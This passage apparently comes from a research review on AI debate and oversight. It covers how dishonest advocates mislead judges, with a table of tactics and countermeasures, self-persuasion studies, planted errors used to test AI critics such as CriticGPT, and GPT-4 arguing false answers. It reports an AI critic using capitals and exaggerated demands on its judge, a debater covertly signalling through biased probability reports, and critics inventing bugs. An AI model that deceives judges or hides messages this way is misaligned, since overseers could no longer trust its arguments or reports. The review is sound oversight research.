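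How the judge words a request matters too. A consultant asked for evidence supporting the other answer can say that there isn't any, and the judge can't check. The participants recommended asking for evidence *against* the other answer, because "it's not in the story" is then a less natural reply. They also recommended telling the consultant what the judge thinks happened if the other answer is right. Honest and dishonest consultants will both try to disprove this account, and a dishonest one may quote something revealing.

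Dishonest consultants were advised to lie about missing evidence when necessary, but often to appear helpful instead. A flat denial can make a judge wonder why anyone would have offered the other answer at all. Judges learned that engaging with questions didn't by itself make a consultant trustworthy. All of this comes from 19 people who knew each other's habits, and Michael and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the advice worked.

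An opponent who has read the same text is a more dependable countermeasure, if they notice what is missing. Parrish and colleagues added a single round of rebuttals, which made little difference, but their judges could also skim the story.

Some false arguments succeed because they match what the judge already expects. The wrong answer in "The Cool War" had a Russian spy making trouble for the Americans, as many readers would expect. The advocate has to do little more than leave that belief unchallenged. Michael and colleagues suggest adding an extra round after a change of sides, which would give the honest debater time to challenge the belief, but nobody has tested this.

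The false side can also accuse the honest side of lying. The physics judges were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so clear evidence of a lie decided the debate. The New York University judges mostly punished apparent lies too, and some voted for the wrong answer because the dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one was lying. Punishing lies discourages them only if judges can tell real lies from false accusations. Judges could ask the accuser to quote the alleged lie and the passage that contradicts it.

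An AI critic trained by Kenton and colleagues used cruder methods. It pointed out real mistakes in mathematical solutions, but it also used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the AI judge reject the solution because of what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers think the critic had an advantage because it could read the solution before responding. Their 150-word limit also left less room for detailed objections that might have helped the judge. With a weaker judge, letting the first model reply to the critique also slowed the decline.

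### Misleading without a false statement

Every false side asserts an untrue answer, but many of these tactics need no other false statement. An advocate can evade, repeat, withhold evidence, quote selectively, play to the judge's expectations or set up a misleading framework while saying only true things. An advocate can also shift between meanings using only sentences that are true on at least one reading. Penalties for proven lies don't deter any of this, and neither does checking sentences one at a time. Anyone labelling such arguments has to record what each argument leads the judge to conclude and what it leaves out.

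An obfuscated argument contains a false statement, but the advocate doesn't know which one it is and may sincerely think that each step is probably true. The advocate is still being dishonest by presenting the whole argument as sound.

A debater can also use true statements to influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which one debater reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. Small inaccuracies don't affect the outcome, so a debater can push every report slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. The amount of information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which reduces the problem but makes more work for the judge. Their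 result is mathematical. They didn't test whether this tactic would change what a person believes, and a study that counts only wrong verdicts couldn't detect such an effect.

The table groups the tactics by whether they require the advocate to say something false beyond the assigned answer. Honest advocates sometimes show the same signs, so the signs are reasons to ask more questions, not proof of dishonesty.

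| Tactic | Tell-tale sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| **No false statement needed** | | |
| Evading questions | Calls a clear question ambiguous, or answers with another question | Structured rounds that end on one narrow claim |
| Misleading framework | Every claim is true, but the opponent can only criticise and never presents its own account | Simultaneous openings; a debate about whether the claims support the answer |
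| Shifting between meanings | A key term changes meaning depending on which claim is under attack | Cross-examining a copy or a teammate who hasn't seen the attack |
| Repeating a point | Returns to a question that the debate has already covered | A charge for choosing the next topic |
| Quoting out of context | Short fragments, or gaps between neighbouring quotations | Asking for the surrounding text |
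| Withholding evidence | Large parts of the text never come up | An opponent with the same text; asking for evidence against the other answer |
| Playing to intuition | The judge feels sure after seeing little evidence | Another round whenever the judge changes sides (untested) |
| **False statement needed** | | |
| Lying about the evidence | A flat denial, or a factual claim without a quotation | An opponent who can quote the text |
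| Overstating certainty | Near-total confidence in a claim that the opponent slightly doubts | Logarithmic scoring of stated probabilities |
| False accusation of lying | No quotation of the two statements that supposedly conflict | Asking the accuser to quote both (untested) |
| Exaggerated criticism | Capitals, demands, and "irrefutable" flaws that the critic doesn't specify | A word limit; a right of reply |
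| **False step that nobody can locate** | | |
| Obfuscated argument | Many steps that all have to hold, and an opponent who is sure of an error but can't find it | Accepting only arguments that survive a few errors, and checking claims at random (proved in theory; rejects some honest arguments) |

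## Debating tournaments, moot courts and mock trials: whether advocates come to believe their side

An advocate who starts out knowing that an answer is false may half believe it by the end. *Self-persuasion* is coming to believe a position because someone assigned you to argue for it. Much of the evidence comes from debating tournaments and from moot courts, in which law students argue practice appeals. The organisers assign the sides, but usually nobody knows either side to be false, and often there is no right answer. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how often false answers win, but they do show how being assigned a side affects what advocates believe.

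### Fifteen minutes of preparation

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round, the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting that the EU introduced freedom of movement, and randomly assigned each team of two to argue for or against it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't research the topic. Then two teams on each side argued for about an hour.

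The debaters answered questions just before they began speaking and just after they finished, before they knew who had won. They estimated the probability that a factual statement favorable to one side was true. For the motion on freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. They also estimated how likely each side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. This excluded their own debate, so the answer reflected how strong they thought the case was, not how well they expected to argue it. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

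| Gap between debaters for and against the motion | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence that the side for the motion wins elsewhere (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations to a charity that fits the motion (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.20 |

At the start of each tournament, debaters who would later be assigned to opposite sides held the same factual beliefs. A gap opened during the 15 minutes of preparation, and an hour of hearing the other side didn't reliably close it. Debaters still took in their opponents' arguments. At the two online tournaments, they could think of 2.8 arguments for the other side on average before the debate and 3.5 after it. When the researchers repeated the factual questions the next day, the gap was still 80% as large as it had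 been after the debate.

Advocates come to believe their side partly because they look for arguments that support it when preparing a case. Debaters came up with almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other, and they seem not to have corrected for their one-sided search. But in Schwardmann and colleagues' analysis, this imbalance accounted for only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

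Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Most of the debaters in Michael and colleagues' story debates also had competitive experience, so they were probably less prone to self-persuasion than novices, but not immune.

### Whether the debaters meant it

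A debater about to give a speech might answer a survey with the view of their assigned side instead of their own, so Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy. A debater who reported a probability r that a statement was true won a cash prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was true and 1 − r² if it was false. Someone who reported 70% had a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, people maximise their chance of winning by reporting what they believe.

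At the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize between €5 and €50, and the larger prize made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds, because a debater could overstate a belief out of loyalty to the team and lose almost nothing. If a debater believes q but reports r, the chance of winning falls by only (r − q)². Overstating a belief by seven percentage points lowers it by 0.07², or about half a percentage point, which costs about 25 cents with a €50 prize. The expected loss was even smaller because the researchers paid out on only one or two randomly chosen answers.

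The answers given the next day are more convincing, because by then the debaters had argued at least one other motion and had no reason to keep acting as if they believed their side of the old one.

The shifts were also modest. They were about a quarter of a standard deviation for factual beliefs and for confidence, and averaged 0.18 standard deviations across all three measures, compared with 0.87 in a set of laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues, who collected those studies, suggest that laboratory researchers may choose topics that leave more room for self-persuasion, and that journals may favour large effects. The size of the shift varied by topic at the tournaments. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, factual beliefs shifted by more than three times the average.

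### Law students and lawyers

Some of the larger laboratory effects come from experiments about a lawsuit. In 1993, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave students the same file on a personal injury case and randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant. On average, the plaintiffs expected a judge to award $14,527 more than the defendants did, according to figures Schwardmann and colleagues compiled. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favoured it.

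Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues then varied when people learned their role. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the file disagreed more about the case's value than pairs who found out afterwards, by roughly one standard deviation. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found an effect about half as large. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute it to people evaluating information selectively.

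The people in these experiments played parties with their own interests at stake, whereas advocates argue for someone else and law schools train them to see both sides. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied moot-court competitions at four American law schools over two years. The students had typically spent more than 30 hours on their cases, and on average, students on each side thought the merits favoured them.

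Advocates can become biased toward their side in less than an hour. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who argued an insider-trading appeal in groups of three as a classroom exercise. In most semesters, they learned their roles, read a short summary and finished a ten-minute argument within about 40 minutes. Each student then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. Half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of those who had played the judge. The gap was about the same in the one semester when students learned their roles five days in advance.

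Spamann points out that a 30-point gap could arise if the role changed the predictions of 30% of the students and had no effect on the other 70%. The averages from the debating tournaments could likewise reflect effects on only some of the debaters. To find out whether a particular advocate believed a particular argument, a researcher has to ask that advocate.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to be neutral doesn't seem to help. Spamann reminded some students, just before they made their predictions, that they were no longer advocates. In the classes where students learned their roles on the day, the gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying people for accuracy hasn't helped much either. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2013) offered people €100 for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated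 criminal case, and those assigned to the prosecution and the defence remained biased.

Asking advocates to write down the weaknesses of their case works better, though not always. Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias this way in their lawsuit experiment. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested the method in an experiment with 468 law students, reported in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. They found that it reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their judgments of what would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also report that an earlier attempt with practising lawyers and their real cases failed.

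A study that needs its advocates to stay aware of the truth could ask those on the false side to set out the best case for the right answer before they write their own arguments. This precaution would take little effort, but it would probably change the arguments as well, since someone who has just listed the evidence against a claim knows what to hide. Nobody seems to have tested it on advocates who were defending answers they knew to be false.

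### Advocates who know the truth

In all these studies, the advocates were unsure who was right, which left room for their beliefs to move. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) came closer to the situation of people who argue for an answer they know is false. In its first experiment, people read about Harrison, a finance director on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some read that he had stolen the money, and others read that he had given it to a children's hospital and that hackers had altered the records. The researchers then assigned everyone to prosecute or defend him in a game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. Some of the prosecutors were trying to convict a man they had been told was innocent.

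The participants rated how far various other acts, such as returning extra change or stealing a bicycle, reflected Harrison's true self.

| | Good acts | Bad acts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 7.2 | 4.8 | +2.4 |
| Prosecutors | 5.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Told he was innocent | 7.0 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Told he was guilty | 6.0 | 5.9 | +0.2 |

In judgments of Harrison's character, the side people were on changed the difference by about 3.0 points, while whether he had committed the crime changed it by about 1.5. People's side had a similar effect whether he was guilty or innocent.

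In another experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger warned people that their role might bias them and told them they had to judge Harrison accurately to win. Defenders still thought better of him than prosecutors did. The effect also appeared among professional lawyers who only imagined being hired by one side in a trade-secrets case and never argued anything. In the experiments where guilt was uncertain, people's roles also influenced their beliefs about guilt.

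We can't tell from the character ratings whether the prosecutors came to doubt that Harrison was innocent. They may have remembered that he was and simply liked him less. Similarly, an advocate in a story debate could still know that the assigned answer is wrong but underestimate the evidence against it. Asking advocates only "Which answer is right?" would not detect this.

### Paying people to say what they don't believe

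The classic experiment on saying something you know is false is *Cognitive consequences of forced compliance* (1959). Festinger and Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid some of them to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. The students later rated the task on a scale from −5 to 5. Students paid $1 rated it 1.8 points higher than students who hadn't been asked to say anything, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

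Festinger and Carlsmith attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Someone who lies for $1 has less of an excuse than someone who lies for $20, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so dull. If this is right, researchers can keep advocates' beliefs from changing by paying them well and making it clear that they can't choose their side.

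A large replication casts doubt on that advice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a later version of the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others were given little choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group's attitudes will move more, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Those who argued against their own opinion still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about a neutral topic.

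Arguing for a position therefore seems to shift attitudes whether or not people feel responsible for choosing it. The replication varied choice, not pay, so it doesn't directly test the difference between $1 and $20. But that difference was found in groups of about 20 students each, and tournament debaters persuade themselves even though they can tell themselves that a random draw picked their side, so I wouldn't rely on high pay to prevent self-persuasion.

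### Whether believing helps an advocate win

If advocates who believe their side are more persuasive, the false arguments that fool the most judges will come disproportionately from people who believed them. A researcher who keeps only the most successful arguments would then collect a higher proportion of honest mistakes to lies.

Some evidence for this comes from a laboratory experiment described in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two of the researchers behind the tournament study. People bet on how well they had done in an intellectual test, and those who learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident that they had. The researchers also manipulated people's confidence directly and found that raising it made them more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across. Only what people say could matter in a written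 debate.

Competitions give mixed evidence on whether believing your side helps you win. At the debating tournaments, people whose initial factual beliefs suited their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the result was only marginally significant. *Attorneys Beware* (Baratz, 2013), summarizing Eigen and Listokin's results, reports that the moot court students with the highest opinion of their case did significantly worse than those who thought it was close. Confidence may have hurt them, but weaker students may also have overlooked the problems with their case, which would make them both overconfident and easy to beat. The laboratory result is better evidence of cause and effect, although persuading people of your own ability is quite different from defending a false reading of a story.

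Listeners may also respond differently to someone who is playing a part. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters in group discussions with devil's advocates, whom the researchers had assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group. The study examined how well the others thought, not whether the dissenter won, so it doesn't give a success rate. But judges in debate studies also know that researchers assigned the sides, and may discount what they hear.

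### Mock trials with a hidden fact

In some experimental trials, one party knows a damaging fact and has a reason to hide it, so that party's belief is not in doubt. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared trials in which the parties controlled the questioning with trials in which the judge did. Questioning by the judge brought out the truth more often when the opponent knew nothing about the hidden fact, but questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent had a clue to it.

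Consultancy and debate resemble judge-led and adversarial trials, respectively. Michael and colleagues found debate clearly better at exposing a liar, but their honest debaters had read the whole story. The trial results suggest that this advantage depends on the honest debater having access to what the liar is hiding, and that it could disappear without that access.

### How to check what an advocate believes

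If an advocate comes to believe the false side, their argument is no longer an example of knowing deception. It should still count in the success rate, because it may still mislead a judge. Advocates are most likely to come to believe the false side if they were unsure to begin with, as some of Parrish and colleagues' writers may have been. Someone who starts out 97% sure that an answer is false can become several points less sure and still be lying when they argue for it.

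To find out whether advocates come to believe their side, researchers should ask them what they privately believe before and after the argument, and pay them for accuracy. They should first ask after the advocates have read the material but before they learn their side, because Babcock and colleagues found that people who know their role read the material differently. They should ask again after the last speech but before the advocates see the verdict or the answer key. The judge and the opponent shouldn't see either answer, and neither answer should affect an advocate's score for persuasion.

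The prize must be large for a misreport to cost an advocate much. Under the rule that Schwardmann and colleagues used, a ten-point misreport costs 0.1², or 1% of the prize, so the prize must be €100 for that misreport to cost €1. If the key may be wrong, paying advocates according to it also rewards them for guessing its answer, even if they disagree with it. It would be better to ask two questions, a paid one about which answer the key marks as correct and an unpaid one about which answer the advocate thinks is right.

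Here is how a researcher might use the answers to label arguments for a false answer (the figures are invented).

| Advocate's probability for the assigned answer, before | After | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Knowing deception throughout |
| 5% | 45% | Deception at first, but the later speeches may be partly sincere |
| 60% | 65% | An honest mistake, or a faulty key |
| 50% | 10% | The advocate realised while arguing that the answer was false |

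Asking advocates for their view before they receive a role may change the result. Spamann suggests that people who have already formed a neutral view might hold on to it. That would suit a researcher who wants advocates to deceive knowingly, but it would make self-persuasion look rarer than it is in studies that don't ask beforehand. To measure the effect of asking, researchers could ask a random half of the advocates before assigning roles and ask all of them afterwards.

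One person's answers are also noisy, since people rarely give the same probability twice. Researchers can better estimate self-persuasion across a whole study by comparing the average probability given by advocates assigned an answer with the average given by those assigned to oppose it, but this takes a fair number of people. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated the seven-point factual gap from 2,217 answers, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If answers varied as much in a study with 300 of them, roughly what 150 debates would yield, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, small enough to detect a seven-point gap most of the time. With 50 answers it would be about 7 points, too large to distinguish a typical amount of self-persuasion from none.

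## Paying people to plant errors for others to find

A *planted error* is a flaw that someone is paid to put into a summary, answer or program so that researchers can test whether others find it. The person writes down what the flaw is, and researchers use that note as the answer key. Advocates who defend a false answer may come to half believe it, but people who plant errors are less likely to, because they have recorded the mistake and don't have to argue for it.

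The note lets researchers check whether a reviewer found the actual flaw, as well as whether the reviewer rejected the work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on supervising AI has measured only the verdict. A judge who rejects a bad proof because of a harmless step then gets full credit, but may well accept the next bad proof.

### Misleading summaries

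Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had contractors at OpenAI summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one, which had to be clearly wrong but in a way that took readers a long time to notice. The researchers asked for a variety of severe flaws, such as contradicting a detail that was hard to find in the text or leaving out something important that was easy to overlook. The writer then described the flaw. OpenAI paid by the hour, so writers earned nothing extra if reviewers missed the flaw. The researchers relied on the instructions to make the flaws subtle.

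Other contractors, who hadn't seen the text before, looked for flaws with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model. Reviewers working alone missed the planted flaw 73% of the time, and those with the model's critiques missed it 55%. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 32 points.

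Reviewers may have missed many of the errors because they read hurriedly. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and the researchers had told reviewers to read only as much as they needed. In an earlier trial, reviewers spent about six minutes on each summary, barely enough time to read 1,500 words once.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from reviewers with help and 73% from those without. But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

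The honest and misleading summaries can also test AI judges, because the researchers know which is which even if nobody finds the flaw. Saunders and colleagues used these pairs to compare two ways of judging with their model. The model either scored each summary directly for whether it had flaws, or wrote critiques of it, and the researchers used the score of the best critique. Direct scoring picked out the honest summary more reliably, however many critiques the model wrote. A model can therefore recognise a bad summary without being able to explain its flaws, possibly by picking up on something irrelevant, such as the writing style.

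### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train critics as well as test them. Contractors at OpenAI added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, a function made several separate empty lists, and the contractor changed it to return the same list several times. The output looks identical when printed, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

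The researchers required contractors to try each bug on an AI critic and confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, but they describe no bonus for bugs that reviewers missed. If the critic catches a bug with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88% of the time, compared with 49% for one it catches 80% of the time and 14% for one it catches 95% of the time. The rule therefore mainly removes obvious bugs. The researchers didn't enforce it strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors had to get their bugs past newer versions.

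Human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, which the researchers trained on this data. (McAleese and colleagues show the rates in a chart without exact figures.) The selection rule should have favoured the humans, since it kept bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. The researchers think the humans did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also often didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were difficult.

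After planting a bug, the contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code to produce the training data. Contractors could easily see which critiques had caught the bug because they knew what it was, and they agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 graded that comparison.

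CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless. Part of the difference is probably because CriticGPT picked out weaker answers, which is useful in itself.

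The critics were less useful for hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly change their accuracy.

### The Wikipedia fooling game

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) turned the task into a game for Google employees. One player got a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim about it, and marked one or two passages that proved or disproved the claim. The instructions were to write claims that would fool someone who answered quickly or didn't look at the evidence. Another player then saw two claims and had to pick the false one.

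Each round was worth up to 120 points. The player lost a point for every second and 30 for every hint. If the player answered correctly, the lost points went to the author. A player who took 20 seconds and two hints would keep 40 points and give the author 80. If the player got it wrong, neither scored, so authors scored most when players answered correctly but needed a lot of time or hints.

That protects the answer key, though it seems an odd way to reward deception, because an author who wrote an impossible or mislabelled claim would earn nothing when players got it wrong. Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, paid their writers whenever a judge chose the false answer, even if the question was unfair. Some players in the Wikipedia game also received money, regardless of their speed or accuracy.

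As authors typed a claim, the game showed which passages a search program would retrieve for it and highlighted the matching words. This encouraged them to use different wording from the article. A model given only the claims correctly classified 61.9% of them as true or false, compared with 79.1% on an earlier collection called FEVER, where phrases such as "incapable of" often gave false claims away. Planted errors, like multiple-choice options, therefore need to be checked for wording that gives away the answer.

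Players picked the wrong claim 20.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who wrote true claims were also trying to make them look false, so this rate doesn't exactly measure how often false claims deceived players.

Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong. About a quarter depended on the timing of events, such as a claim that animal hunts at the Colosseum continued until the 10th century, although the article gave evidence of them only until 523. Another quarter required some other kind of reasoning, and 22% used paraphrase. For instance, one author wrote that critics had accused the novel *Sister Carrie* of taking the Lord's title in vain, when they had complained that it never mentioned God. A further 16% used wording that led the search program to an irrelevant passage. As with the reading questions from QuALITY, the hardest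 items need the most checking. Four of the 50 claims were faulty, two because the label was wrong and two because a necessary passage was missing.

### Planted errors and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than natural ones. But their comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already noticed and described.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports the opposite for code that describes computer chips. Twelve AI models reviewed 42 designs, once with a real bug from a language model and once with a bug made by changing a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). These results are compatible, because someone trying to hide a bug will usually do better than a program that swaps one symbol for another. Researchers therefore can't assume that planted errors are harder or easier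 to find than natural ones.

Planted errors can also differ in kind from natural ones. The basic form of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted, and its reviews could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's on natural bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural bugs.

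Making planted errors look natural may not be enough. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that found no evidence that experts could reliably tell artificial bugs from natural ones. But even if each bug is realistic, a collection of them can contain too many of one kind and none of another. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), artificial multiplication errors covered between 95% and 99% of the errors that three models made naturally, but training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves. Checking someone else's work may be easier to learn than correcting one's own, so this result doesn't rule out using such errors to train judges.

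As a compromise between planting errors and waiting for them, researchers can choose conditions in which a model is likely to go wrong and keep the mistakes it makes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test the detection of AI falsehoods, calls the result "semi-natural" data. An expert then has to find and mark each mistake, which costs more than having the person who planted an error record it. Recchia and colleagues used both approaches across medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They selected some solutions because models had got them wrong, and asked models to introduce flaws into others. Experts reviewed these flaws and sometimes rewrote them.

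Planting errors lets researchers control the mixture of error types. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 artificial logic errors, adjusted so that the most common types didn't crowd out rarer ones, such as circular reasoning. A sensible plan is to train on a broad mixture of planted errors and keep a set of natural ones for testing.

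### What critics can do now, and their false alarms

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a particular bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing between them with a score that added a bonus for each passage criticised. People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes gave answers the wrong label after reading about an invented bug, so a critic can mislead a judge even when nobody has told it to.

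Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by late 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. CriticGPT influenced their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer could search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. They don't say whether it learned from planted bugs, so its success isn't direct evidence that planting bugs works.

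They deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their rule is to make a comment only if the expected saving from a correct warning outweighs the cost of checking it plus the expected harm from a false one. Suppose checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment is worthwhile when the reviewer is more than 21% sure. If it would save only ten minutes, the reviewer has to be more than 75% sure. (These times are invented.)

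Programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments, and 46% when the change was written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The remaining comments weren't all false alarms, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment about something minor. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a critic can be more sensitive when it is used in training than when people have to read its comments, but warn that a model trained against it may become overly cautious.

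False alarms were the larger problem in the chip-design tests too. The models rejected about 22% of correct designs but missed only 5.6% of real bugs. If one design in ten had a bug, about two-thirds of all rejections would be mistaken. Researchers can't measure false alarms with a collection that contains only flawed work, so they need to also include correct work, ideally the version of each piece from before someone planted the error.

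Researchers also need to check that a planted error is real. At first, most models in *RTLReviewBench* seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source, but all of these misses came from three items that the simulator had mislabelled. For mathematical solutions, *SPC* (2025) describes an automatic check. A model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This removes harmless changes, but also errors the model sometimes recovers from, which may be the subtle ones.

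### A marked flaw or a defended answer

A planted error shows a judge where the work goes wrong, but nobody argues that the work is right. When someone defends a false answer, the judge sees how they select evidence and respond to objections, but isn't shown which parts are misleading.

| | Planted error | Defended false answer |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers collect | The flaw, its location and an explanation, often with a correct version | An argument, supporting evidence and sometimes replies to objections |
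| What is missing | Any attempt to defend the flaw | A record of where the argument misleads |
| Common fault in the key | The change does no harm, or the work has other errors | The question is arguable |
| Most useful for | Judges who check work in detail, such as code reviewers | Judges who hear debates or question a consultant |

Planted errors are the better choice for a judge that reviews code or checks each step of a proof, because researchers can reward the judge for identifying the line with the error and penalise it for objecting to a sound one. But these examples don't show whether the judge would stick to a correct objection if the author argued back.

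A judge learning to decide between two advocates needs examples of people defending answers. If the examples record only which side was right, the judge may learn a shortcut, such as trusting whoever uses more quotations. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking the advocate for the false answer, after the debate, to list the evidence they withheld and the quotations they took out of context. This would take a few minutes, and the advocate knows best what they tried to hide. It wouldn't work for an obfuscated argument, where the advocate can't find the flaw either.

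For an omission, in either kind of example, the key has to point to the missing passage in the original text.

The two methods can also be combined. A researcher could plant an error in a worked solution, have one advocate defend the solution, and have another attack it without knowing where the error is. Recchia and colleagues suggest using marked errors to find out whether debaters point to real flaws or win judges over with specious objections. If the attacker won by criticising a sound step, the judge would have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Researchers who counted only verdicts would record this as a success for debate, but they could detect the problem by comparing the criticism with the marked error.

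## Whether people or models should write the false arguments

Until about 2024, researchers who wanted skilled false arguments had to pay people to write them, because language models argued badly for wrong answers. By 2026, models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. This doesn't settle who should write the arguments, because most of the newer experiments measure persuasion in general. A model that persuades well may still refuse to defend a false claim, or defend it in a way that reveals it is false.

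### GPT-4 in 2023

The New York University team tested GPT-4 alongside its human debaters, with human judges and the same kind of stories and character limits. In 76 consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, so GPT-4 succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Oddly, judges were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer.

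Judges believed honest human consultants about 88% of the time, so GPT-4 was less convincing than people whether it defended the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or got it to argue well for the other answer, could be fairly sure it was defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 was honest, judges never got such a clear sign and continued to doubt it.

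GPT-4 also handled evidence poorly. As a consultant, it averaged 169 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 402 for people. About a quarter of what it quoted repeated its earlier quotations.

In the 87 debates where GPT-4 argued both sides, the false side won 22% of the time, compared with 16% in debates between people. The difference is probably due to GPT-4 arguing the true side weakly rather than lying better than people do. A fair comparison of human and model liars in debates would therefore give both the same opponent.

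### Picking the most persuasive of sixteen

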